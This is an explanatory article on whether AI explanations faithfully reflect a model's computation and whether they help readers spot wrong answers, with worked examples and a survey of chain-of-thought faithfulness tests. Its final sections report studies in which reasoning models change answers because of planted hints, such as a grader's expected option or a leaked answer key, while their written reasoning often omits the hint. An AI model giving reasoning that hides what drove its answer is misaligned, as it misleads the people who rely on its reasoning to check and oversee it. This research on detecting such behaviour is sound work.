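# Faithful Explanations and Explanations That Predict Errors

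## What do "faithful" and "error-predictive" mean?

An explanation of an AI system's answer is text or another display presented as the reason for that answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three common forms: highlighted words in the input, free-text justifications (rationales), and the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes while working toward an answer. People use explanations to learn how the system reached its answer and whether the answer is right. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the system reached the answer. It is error-predictive to the extent that a reader can use it to tell wrong answers from right ones. Researchers often treat these as one property, though an explanation can have either without the other.

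### A wrong answer and its parts

An early example illustrates the difference. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) gave InstructGPT, an early language model from OpenAI, four short paragraphs and a question: how many chapters does Yōko Shōji's most famous manga have? According to one paragraph, Shōji wrote "Seito Shokun!". According to another, the chapters of "Seito Shokun!" fill 24 collected volumes. (The question confuses chapters with volumes, but the expected answer is 24.) The other two paragraphs are decoys with nearly the same wording, one about "Pedro Rubens!" with 64 volumes and one about "Mulder Scully!" with 14.

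The model wrote that Shōji's most famous manga is "Seito Shokun!", that it has 64 chapters, and that the answer is 64. A reader has to decide whether to accept that answer.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the manga case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | the input | the four paragraphs and the question |
| Ŷ | the system's answer | 64 |
| Y | the true answer | 24 |
| Z | the computation that led from X to Ŷ | not visible in the output |
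| E | the explanation | the two sentences about Shōji and "Seito Shokun!" |
| W | the error: 1 when Ŷ differs from Y, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| S | what the reader has before reading E | depends on the reader |

The letters vary from paper to paper. Sun, for one, writes z for the explanation itself.

### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A system can produce E and Ŷ in either order. A predict-then-explain system generates Ŷ from X, then E from X and Ŷ. An explain-then-predict system generates E from X, then Ŷ from X and E. Ye and Durrett tried both. They had the model pick the most likely next word at every step, so a post-hoc explanation, which the model generates after the answer, could not have influenced that answer.

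Like the manga explanation, a chain of thought comes before the answer. It is the reasoning that a language model writes out step by step. Sun notes that researchers introduced chains of thought mainly to make models more accurate, and their use as explanations was a by-product. The model reads its own earlier words while it computes later ones, so the text is both an output and part of Z. The reasoning is load-bearing if changing it would change the final answer.

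A chain of thought can be "post-hoc" even though it is written before the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to cases where the steps rationalise an answer the model had already reached.

### Faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) reports that work on written explanations follows this definition, and uses it for both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought. In the table's notation, faithfulness is a relation between E and Z.

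That relation does not involve the true answer Y, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use correct labels when they evaluate faithfulness. It should be possible to explain a wrong prediction just as well as a right one. They also argue that researchers should not ask people whether an explanation seems faithful, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

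Suppose that InstructGPT took the number 64 from the paragraph about "Pedro Rubens!" because the similar wording misled it. This is a guess, and the output doesn't settle it. A faithful explanation would then mention that paragraph, even though relying on it was a mistake. The model's explanation doesn't mention it, and so would omit the step that went wrong. It may still be accurate about the last step, because the model wrote "64 chapters" before its answer and could have copied the number from there.

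Mixed cases like this are one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that an explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and will deviate from that process for some inputs. They expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, down to a single input.

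Shen and colleagues define a yes-or-no task for a single input: given one question and one chain of thought, decide whether the chain reflects the model's internal reasoning. They concede that nobody can observe the internal reasoning, so no direct ground truth exists. With an open model, an engineer can in fact record every number in Z, but those numbers don't include a description in human terms that could be compared with two English sentences. This is why tests of faithfulness rely on proxies, and why Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the existing tests measure only whether a model's outputs agree with each other.

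### Error-predictive value

Ye and Durrett's table gives InstructGPT 62% correct answers on the test set that contains questions like the manga one. A reader who knows that figure and nothing else starts with a 38% chance that "64" is wrong. Error-predictive value is about how much the explanation improves on that starting point:

I(W; E | S) = H(W | S) − H(W | S, E)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a yes-or-no question, it ranges from 0 bits, when the reader is sure, to 1 bit, when both outcomes are equally likely. H(W | S) is the reader's uncertainty about whether the answer is wrong, given what the reader already has. H(W | S, E) is the uncertainty that remains after the reader also sees the explanation. The difference, called conditional mutual information, is how much the explanation reduces that uncertainty on average, in bits.

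Suppose four of ten answers are wrong. A reader who knows only that rate has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether a given answer is right. Now suppose six of the explanations sound assured and four sound hesitant, and that five of the assured ones and one of the hesitant ones accompany right answers. A reader who notices the tone has 0.71 bits of uncertainty on average, so the explanations provide about 0.26 bits of information about whether an answer is right. This calculation doesn't use Z. The result also describes a set of cases, whereas faithfulness can be assessed for a single explanation.

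An explanation's value depends heavily on S. A reader who knows that the true answer is 24 has no doubt to remove, so every explanation has zero value for them. A reader who has never seen the four paragraphs gets little from the manga explanation, because "64 chapters" looks no more suspicious than "24 chapters" would. A reader who has the paragraphs but little time may gain a lot, because they only need to check one number next to one title.

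That last reader poses a puzzle for the formula. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that if a program computes an explanation from the input and the prediction, an ideal reader who already has both gains nothing from it. (In their notation, S is instead the state of the world that the reader wants to know.) The manga case makes the theorem look almost trivial, because the ideal reader has already found 24 by reading the paragraphs and doesn't need an explanation. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers people such explanations is assuming that people don't extract everything from the input, which is surely true.

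*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) adapts the measure to readers with limited computing power. The paper gives the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. In the standard theory, they carry as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted versions, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. A real reader would need them decrypted to learn the plans. Xu and colleagues therefore compute the same drop in uncertainty, but only with prediction methods the reader can use. I(W; E | S) makes most sense in this form for human readers of AI answers, because an explanation may make an error easier to find without containing any new facts.

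Other papers have applied related measures to explanations. *REV* (2022) uses conditional information to score what a written rationale adds beyond a vacuous one that restates the question and the answer. That score concerns support for an answer, whereas W concerns whether the answer is wrong. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) is closer to W, since it measures a signal's value by the information it gives about the outcome the decision depends on, not only about the AI's prediction.

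### Plausible, factual, consistent

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, regardless of where it came from. The manga explanation is plausible because it gives a title, a number, and a conclusion that follows.

An explanation is factual if its statements are true of the source text or the world. The manga explanation is not factual, because the paragraph on "Seito Shokun!" has 24.

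An explanation is consistent if, taken as true, it supports the answer. The manga explanation is consistent because 64 would be the right answer if the manga had 64 chapters.

Ye and Durrett give an example with the opposite pattern. The question was whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. The model copied both birth dates correctly from the text, 1835 for Atzerodt and 1808 for Johnson, but answered Atzerodt. The explanation is factual but inconsistent with the answer. A reader without the source text can easily catch this error but not the one in the manga case, so which defects are useful depends on S.

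None of these three terms refers to Z, but the literature often uses similar words for different things. Ye and Durrett call an explanation factual if it is "faithfully grounded" in the input, which means it is faithful to a text and not to a computation. Parcalabescu and Frank use "self-consistency" to describe a model's behaviour across altered inputs, not whether one explanation supports one answer. Sun uses a broader term, "utility", for whether an explanation helps users reach their goal, such as a more accurate decision. Error-predictive value is one narrow part of utility.

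### Two ways to score a warning signal

Researchers often turn the explanation into a score, such as a rating of how suspicious it looks, and measure how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones. They rarely report error-predictiveness in bits.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose five answers have suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the answers at 0.9 and 0.4 are wrong. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 outranks all three right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.4 outranks the two at 0.3 and 0.1. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

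Selective accuracy is the accuracy on the answers that remain after the most suspicious are discarded. With all five answers kept, it is 60%. Discarding the one at 0.9 raises it to 75%. Discarding the one at 0.6 as well lowers it to 67%, because that answer was right. Keeping only the two least suspicious raises it to 100%. Even a perfect signal could not raise the initial 60%, because only three of the five answers are right. Selective accuracy therefore depends on how often the system errs, unlike AUROC. Ye and Durrett plot accuracy against the share of answers kept and report the area under that curve as "AUC", which is a different measure from AUROC.

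Neither score accounts for S by itself. A system often attaches a confidence score, such as a probability, to its answer, and that score may already rank the wrong answers well. An explanation that only repeats the confidence score can therefore reach a high AUROC without adding any information. It is fairer to compare the confidence score alone with the confidence score and the explanation together. Ye and Durrett did this on a set of sentence-pair problems, fitting one small linear model to the answer probabilities and another to the probabilities plus a measure of how many of the explanation's words occur in the source sentence.

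### Why people run the two together

The word "trustworthy" is part of the cause. Jacovi and Goldberg found it used as a synonym for faithfulness, and Parcalabescu and Frank call faithful explanations instrumental for trustworthy AI. But to someone deciding whether to accept the answer "64", a trustworthy explanation sounds like evidence that the answer is right.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it is both procedurally correct and an accurate reflection of the model's decision process. If InstructGPT had truthfully written that it took 64 from the "Pedro Rubens!" paragraph, its explanation would be faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition but not under Barez and colleagues', because taking a number from the wrong paragraph is not sound procedure. Faithfulness measured their way should go along with correct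 answers, partly because the definition requires correct procedure. Shen and colleagues complain that existing evaluations often mix faithfulness with accuracy in this way. The unfaithfulness measures in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), by contrast, show no consistently clear association with answer correctness.

The other cause is that a visible slip looks like the origin of the error. Someone who compares the manga explanation with the paragraphs sees 64 where 24 should be, and concludes that the model answered wrongly because it misread the number. The slip is a good reason to reject the answer, but this conclusion about its cause is a guess. If the model had settled on 64 first and then written a sentence to fit, the explanation would contain the same slip, but the wrong answer would have caused it.

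People are poor at this kind of causal reading, and cannot tell from the text what made the model write what it wrote. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, used reasoning texts by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 for 15 school mathematics problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. Then they asked 80 readers which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would change the later one. The readers were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of the readers agreed on a choice, it was right only about 40% of the time. The test uses a strict notion of influence, since a fact that the text repeats elsewhere can seem to have none. It also does not show that readers miss mistakes, because the models had solved every problem.

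An explanation can also contain a mistake when the final answer is right. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to get the correct perimeter without mentioning the change. A reader who assumed the 16 had made the answer wrong would have rejected a correct answer.

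## Does either property guarantee the other?

Neither property guarantees the other. The definition of faithfulness leaves out the true answer Y, and the definition of error-predictive value leaves out the computation Z. If the facts in the world changed but a system, its answers and its explanations stayed the same, the explanations would be just as faithful. But different answers would now be wrong, so the explanations could become better or worse at predicting errors. If instead the facts stayed the same and the system used a different computation to produce the same answers and explanations, the explanations would predict errors just as well, but they might describe a computation that never took place.

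Measures of faithfulness leave Y out too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses one called infidelity, for explanations that give each part of the input a weight:

INFD = E[(φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Here x is the input, I is a random change to it, s is the model's score and φ is the list of weights. The term φᵀI is the change in score that the weights predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. The measure is the average, written E, of the squared difference between the two. Computing it requires only the weights and the model's scores. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test for written explanations in which an observer predicts a model's answer to a related question, with and without the explanation. The observer scores a point for correctly predicting the model's answer, even if that answer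 is false.

An experiment in *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) came close to changing only the facts. Eshbaugh trained a neural network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a simple linear formula to imitate it. The formula matched the network about equally well in that middle range and in the top 10% of incomes, with an R² of about 0.65 in both (1 would be a perfect match). But the network's typical error rose from 0.52 in the middle range to 0.93 at the top. Someone who checked only the match would have had no warning of this increase. Matching outputs is a weak kind of faithfulness, since two systems can agree for different reasons.

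The argument from definitions isn't quite enough to show that neither property guarantees the other. A triangle with three equal sides always has three equal angles, even though the definition of equal sides doesn't mention angles. We need cases where each property is present without the other.

### Four cases

Suppose a lender approves a loan whenever the applicant's income exceeds 40,000, and prints the rule with every approval: "Approved because your income of 52,000 exceeds 40,000." That is the whole computation, so the explanation is completely faithful. An approval counts as wrong if the borrower later defaults. Out of 1,000 approved borrowers, 100 default because they lose their jobs, and the default rate is the same at every income. A loan reviewer should therefore put the risk of default at 10% both before and after reading the explanation, whatever income it gives.

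Suppose a system tosses a coin to answer questions about which of two novels came out first. A separate writer, who knows the dates, has to justify each answer. The writer gives the real dates if they support the answer and invents one if they don't. Asked about *Bleak House* (1853) and *Middlemarch* (1871), the system answers *Middlemarch*, and the writer explains that *Middlemarch* appeared in 1849, four years before *Bleak House*. The explanation is entirely unfaithful, because the system never compared any dates. But a reader who remembers that *Middlemarch* is from the 1870s, and doesn't know when *Bleak House* came out, can now tell that the answer is unreliable.

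The coin gets about 500 of 1,000 such questions right. A reader who recognises 40% of the invented dates catches 200 wrong answers and raises no false alarms. Of the remaining 800 answers, 300 are wrong, so the chance that any one of them is wrong falls from 50% to 37.5%. This works because a wrong guess about which novel came first can only be supported by at least one false date. It would work less well if the writer sometimes made up dates for correct guesses too.

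Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. These highlights would help people make better decisions, even though the highlighted items had nothing to do with the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better decisions by users aren't evidence of faithfulness.

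Faithful explanations can expose errors too. Suppose the lender's software reads incomes from scanned forms and adds an extra digit in 50 of the 1,000 approvals. A shop assistant who earns 21,000 is then told, "Approved because your income of 210,000 exceeds 40,000." This explanation is faithful because the software did compare 210,000 with 40,000. A reviewer who knows the applicant's job will notice that the income looks wrong. If 40 of those 50 borrowers default, and 60 of the other 950 do, the reviewer should estimate the risk of default at 80% when the stated income looks wrong and about 6% otherwise.

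An explanation can have neither property. Suppose the lender keeps the original income rule but prints "Approved because of your long history with us" on every letter. The sentence misdescribes the computation. It also goes to both the 100 borrowers who default and the 900 who don't, so knowing it leaves the estimated risk of default at 10%.

| Case | Faithful? | Uncertainty before reading E (bits) | Uncertainty after (bits) | Error-predictive value (bits) |
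| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income rule printed in full | yes | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Income rule with scanning errors | yes | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Coin toss with invented dates, reader recognises 40% | no | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Same sentence on every letter | no | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

All four combinations are therefore possible, though thought experiments can't show how common each one is. Guo and colleagues make a related claim, that properties like faithfulness are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for human understanding.

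### What an ideal reader can learn

The reviewer who read the lender's full rule learned nothing about which loans would fail. The same is true of any explanation, faithful or not, under these conditions:

- The model and whatever writes the explanation know about Y only through the input X.
- The reader sees X and the answer Ŷ.
- The reader knows P(Y | X), which is how likely each possible true answer is for each input.

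The proof takes three steps.

1. Once X is fixed, nothing else connects the system to Y. The explanation is therefore just as likely to come out a certain way whatever the true answer is: P(E | X, Ŷ, Y) = P(E | X, Ŷ).
2. Bayes' rule gives P(Y | X, Ŷ, E) = P(Y | X, Ŷ) × P(E | X, Ŷ, Y) / P(E | X, Ŷ). The two probabilities of E are equal by step 1, so they cancel, and P(Y | X, Ŷ, E) = P(Y | X, Ŷ). The answer Ŷ is redundant for the same reason, so both are equal to P(Y | X).
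3. The chance that the answer is wrong is 1 − P(Y = Ŷ | X), with or without the explanation. So H(W | X, Ŷ, E) = H(W | X, Ŷ), and the explanation's error-predictive value is zero.

Z doesn't appear in these steps, so the result would be the same whether E were an exact transcript of the computation or entirely made up.

Guo and colleagues prove their similar theorem differently, using the statistician David Blackwell's work on comparing sources of information by the decisions they support. Their theorem covers explanations that a fixed function computes from the input and the prediction. They also show that the AI's prediction is no use to an ideal reader who has all the information the model had. The argument from Bayes' rule also covers language models that choose their words partly at random, as long as the randomness is unrelated to Y.

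The result depends on its conditions, and each of them can fail. Suppose a loan officer phones the applicant's employer before writing the explanation, and mentions in it that the firm is closing next month. The explanation now contains information about Y that isn't in the application, and even an ideal reader should use it.

Or suppose the reader doesn't see the input X. Suppose also that borrowers who earn under 60,000 default 16% of the time, those who earn more default 4% of the time, and approvals are split evenly between the two groups. A reviewer who knows these rates but sees only the word "approved" should estimate a 10% risk of default. The explanation "your income of 52,000 exceeds 40,000" raises that estimate to 16%. A reviewer who also has the application form learns nothing from the explanation.

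The condition that fails most often is that the reader knows P(Y | X), which for a factual question means knowing the answer. The coin-toss example doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof is about an ideal reader, and the invented date is useful only to someone who doesn't already know that *Bleak House* came first.

### Readers with limited time and knowledge

Guo and colleagues describe several kinds of imperfect reader. Some work from a blurred version of the input, and an explanation helps them if it is easier to use than the input itself. Others have the right beliefs but choose erratically because they lack time or computing power. An explanation can help them decide when to accept the system's answer, for example by highlighting features they know are irrelevant. A reader who knows nothing about how inputs or predictions relate to the truth cannot judge an explanation, and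 benefits only if it directly gives something like the probability that the answer is right.

A result about image and signal processing shows how large the gap between ideal and real readers can be. Under the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, if Z is computed from X alone, it can't contain more information about Y than X does. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) study a program trained on a limited number of labelled examples to sort cases into two classes. They prove that simplifying the data first, by dropping dimensions that contain only noise, always lowers the program's approximate error rate.

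For instance, suppose there are ten labelled examples per class, 1,000 measurements per case, and class averages four standard deviations apart. The formula gives an error rate of about 30% on the raw data. Compressing the 1,000 measurements to 100 while keeping the difference between the classes lowers the predicted rate to about 10%. A program that used the exact distributions would be wrong about 2% of the time either way. The theorem concerns compression that keeps this difference, so it doesn't imply that every simplification helps. A good explanation might work in a similar way, by directing the reader to the part of the input that matters.

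Xu and colleagues define usable information, their measure for limited readers, in terms of the set V of prediction methods that the reader can use. Each method f turns what the reader has into a probability for each outcome. The reader's uncertainty is then the average penalty under the best available method. With the error W as the thing to predict, this becomes:

H_V(W | S) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[S](W) over all f in V

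I_V(E → W | S) = H_V(W | S) − H_V(W | S, E)

The second line follows *Conditional probing* (2021), which extended the measure to information beyond a baseline. If V contains every possible method, the formulas reduce to the ordinary ones. For a narrower V, processing can increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) reconciles this with the data processing inequality by explaining that the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

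Suppose a system answers questions about 50-page contracts, and 40% of its answers are wrong. The reader starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. Each answer depends on one clause, and the reader has time to check one page. Without an explanation, the reader has a 1 in 50 chance of opening the right page, which leaves about 0.95 bits of uncertainty on average. If every explanation names the right page, the reader can check the clause and resolve all of it. The explanations therefore remove about 0.95 more bits than checking a random page would, but they remove none for someone who has already read and understood the whole contract.

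It makes no difference to the reader whether the system took its answer from that page or found a suitable page afterwards. *Truthful AI* (2021) similarly notes that reasoning that doesn't reflect the actual process "might still help humans evaluate the claim". *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) goes further, arguing that medical decision rules should be judged by whether people can verify the output, not by whether the reasoning is authentic. That seems right for accepting or rejecting an answer, but being able to verify an output doesn't help someone who wants to know how the system will behave on the next patient.

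Information can also help in ways other than checking. Guo and colleagues point out that a summary of the model's accuracy, the same for every case, can be useful if it leads people to rely on their own knowledge when the model is weak.

*REV* applies usable information to score a written rationale against a vacuous one. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One trained model estimates the probability of the answer from that sentence alone, and another estimates it from the sentence plus the real rationale. If the first estimate is 0.5 and the second is 0.9, the score is log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.85 bits. *RORA* (2024) scores rationales with the same kind of conditional measure.

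These scores don't reveal much about errors. Chen and colleagues, who developed *REV*, scored chains of thought from two older language models on commonsense questions. OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and had an average score of 0.92, while Google's LaMDA was right only 59% of the time but averaged 0.99. Within each model, right and wrong answers received similar scores. We should expect this, because the score measures support for whichever answer the model gave. Measuring error-predictive value would mean training the two evaluators to predict W instead.

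Usable information can also overstate how much explanations help people. Xu and colleagues require every set V to include the option of ignoring the extra information, so the measure can never be negative. But people can't always ignore a plausible explanation, and one that supports a wrong answer may leave them worse off than no explanation. Guo and colleagues account for this by also measuring how much better or worse people do when they receive the explanation.

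### Would complete knowledge of the computation be enough?

Someone might object that the explanations in these examples are too short, and that a reader who knew everything about Z would see every error. *Beyond transparency* (2025) describes a view of this kind, on which people are justified in believing an algorithm's output because they have surveyed its inner workings. In its example, a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) returns the drug baricitinib, and people are justified in believing the result because they have access to how the graph works.

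The lender is a counterexample. The income rule is all of Z and the reviewer knows it completely, but 100 of the 1,000 borrowers still default. The rule shows the reviewer that the lender ignores job security and suggests what kind of error to expect, but to find out which approvals are wrong, the reviewer would need to know who will lose their job. Likewise, inspecting the knowledge graph can show how it led to baricitinib, but whether the drug works depends on what happens to patients. The proof above covers this too, because a complete record of Z is one possible E.

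The objection is more plausible for questions where the input settles the answer, since the model may have worked out the correct answer internally and then output something else. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found evidence of this. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a model's internal numbers, recovered both the answer the model was about to give and the correct one. Probes that predicted whether the first digit of the answer was right reached 80–90% accuracy in the model's later layers and roughly chance in the early layers. So Z can be very informative for a reader who can't do the sum.

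That success still depended on knowing the truth, because the researchers trained the error detectors on examples labelled right or wrong. It also depended on how the errors arose. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its statements are true. If a model makes a false statement through the same recall process that produces its true ones, its internal state may look much the same.

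Access to Z may also add less than it seems to. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared probes with the margin between the scores a model gives its possible outputs. In a controlled verification task, most of the probes' apparent advantage was already present in that margin. The advantage came largely from the model's decision threshold being in the wrong place, which could be corrected without internal access. The exceptions included cases where the model reversed the meanings of symbolic labels, which no change of threshold could fix.

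## How do researchers test whether an explanation is faithful?

Researchers can't compare an explanation with Z directly, so they usually change the model's input or its written reasoning and check how this affects the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that they couldn't say how much weight each of their tests deserved without a separate way to see how the model reasons. They treated each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

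| Test | What researchers change | What counts as unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same answer | whether the model writes a chain of thought | the answer stays the same |
| Cutting short | how much of the chain of thought the model can use | the answer stays the same |
| Inserted mistake | one sentence of the chain of thought | the answer stays the same |
| Step removal | one step, which they delete | the answer's probability barely moves |
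| Hint | the question, by adding a hint | the answer switches to the hinted one and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint |
| Concept edit | one fact in the question, such as a person's age | the explanation cites different facts from those that sway the answer |
| Simulatability | whether an observer sees the explanation | the observer predicts the model no better with it |

### Removing or damaging the reasoning

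For the same-answer test, the model answers each question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain of thought. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, write the score as:

U = (1/|D|) Σ 1[NoCoT(x) = CoT(x)]

D is the set of questions, and the sum runs over every question x in D. The term 1[…] is 1 when the direct answer matches the answer after the chain of thought, and 0 otherwise. A model that gives matching answers to 80 of 100 questions scores 0.8. Lanham and colleagues reasoned that if the model would have given the same answer without the chain of thought, there is no strong reason to believe the chain of thought is faithful.

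One of their sample questions shows the weakness of this test. The model had to add 264 and 964, wrote the sum out in parts, and got 1228. A large model may also get 1228 without writing any steps. The test then counts the written steps as unfaithful, whether or not they resemble the arithmetic inside the model. Lanham and colleagues found that answers with and without written steps matched more often for larger models and easier sums. Larger models may write less faithful reasoning, but they may just be better at answering without it. Lanham and colleagues also accept that reasoning can be post-hoc and still be faithful.

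Bentham and colleagues noticed that answers can also match because weak models tend to pick the same letter whatever the options say. To correct for this, they shuffled the options, had the model answer directly again, and measured the share N of questions on which it picked the same letter both times. They then divided U by N.

Suppose two models both have a U of 0.9 on questions with four options. One nearly always picks A, so its N is also 0.9 and its corrected score is 1. The other knows the answers and still chooses them when the options are reordered. It picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so its N is about 0.25 and its corrected score is about 3.6. With this correction, small models no longer looked especially unfaithful, and the score rose closely with accuracy.

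For the other tests, Lanham and colleagues kept the chain of thought but damaged it. They cut it off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from what remained. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems. An unchanged answer is ambiguous here too, because a model that has read "24% of 30%" may do the multiplication without writing it down.

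The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's written reasoning. In one algebra problem, 30% of "Huhulians" own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. Another model then changed the 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, and the original model continued from the altered text. It got 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

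The answer changed, so the model was relying on its reasoning. But 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had picked the closest option, its answer would have stayed the same, and the test would have counted the reasoning as post-hoc even though the model had just followed it. A model that notices a planted mistake and corrects it would also keep its answer. Some of the planted mistakes may not have been mistakes, since Lanham and colleagues judged only that at least 80% were plausible mistakes.

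A changed answer doesn't prove faithfulness either, because the text could help the model in ways unrelated to its meaning, such as by giving it extra computing time or letting it encode information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues tested both possibilities. Accuracy didn't improve over answering directly when they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, and it stayed about the same when another model reworded the reasoning. This suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered, at least for the model they tested.

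Deleting single steps gives a finer measure. If the chain of thought c has n steps, c₁ to cₙ, the mean change in the answer's probability is:

Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ |P(Ŷ | X, c) − P(Ŷ | X, c without cᵢ)|

Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 after reading all four of its reasoning steps. Deleting each step in turn lowers the probability to 0.88, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.70. The changes are 0.02, 0.45, 0 and 0.20, so the mean is about 0.17, and most of it comes from the second step. A mean near zero suggests that the answer doesn't depend on the steps, but it can also result from repetition, since deleting one of two steps that state the same fact may change nothing.

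Tutek and colleagues (2025) remove a reasoning step from the model instead of from the text. They retrain the model until it is less likely to produce that step, then check whether its direct answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that researchers can use this test only on questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought.

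Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look inside the model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They find the features active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. Then they subtract those shared features from the direct run and measure how far the answer's probability falls.

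Subtracting the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the shared features do matter to the answer. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted how far the probability fell. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to show an above-median fall. The same-answer test would count every question in this experiment as unfaithful, because the two answers always match.

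*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measures how much of the answer's dependence on the question runs through the written reasoning. One of its measures is H(A | C), the uncertainty that remains about the answer A given the chain of thought C. The experiments use arithmetic problems with hints that are correct 75% of the time, so a model can reach about 75% accuracy by copying the hint. Changes to the training procedure reduced H(A | C) and made answers depend more on the reasoning and less directly on the question.

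### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with B. Researchers repeat the question but add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model switches to C. The hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. The score is:

mention rate = (switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

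Chen, Benton and colleagues ran the test at Anthropic in 2025, using both correct and incorrect hints. They tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, the mention rate was 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning helped at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*.

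Even so, reasoning models may be more faithful than other models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned cues significantly more often.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong option. The mention rate varied by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and by kind of hint. The table leaves out hints that only rearranged the options, because they rarely changed an answer and added no text for the model to mention.

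| What the hint claims | Switched answers | Mention rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

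The models mentioned hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved social pressure. Young cites a similar pattern from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

These numbers depend heavily on how researchers judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and got 69.7% overall. A second method, which first searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the phrase-searching method (98.9%) and seventh under Claude (68.3%). A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, but Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion.

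DeepSeek-R1's mention rate was 74.8% in this experiment, nearly twice its earlier 39%. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. I would not compare mention rates from two papers without first checking for differences like these.

 

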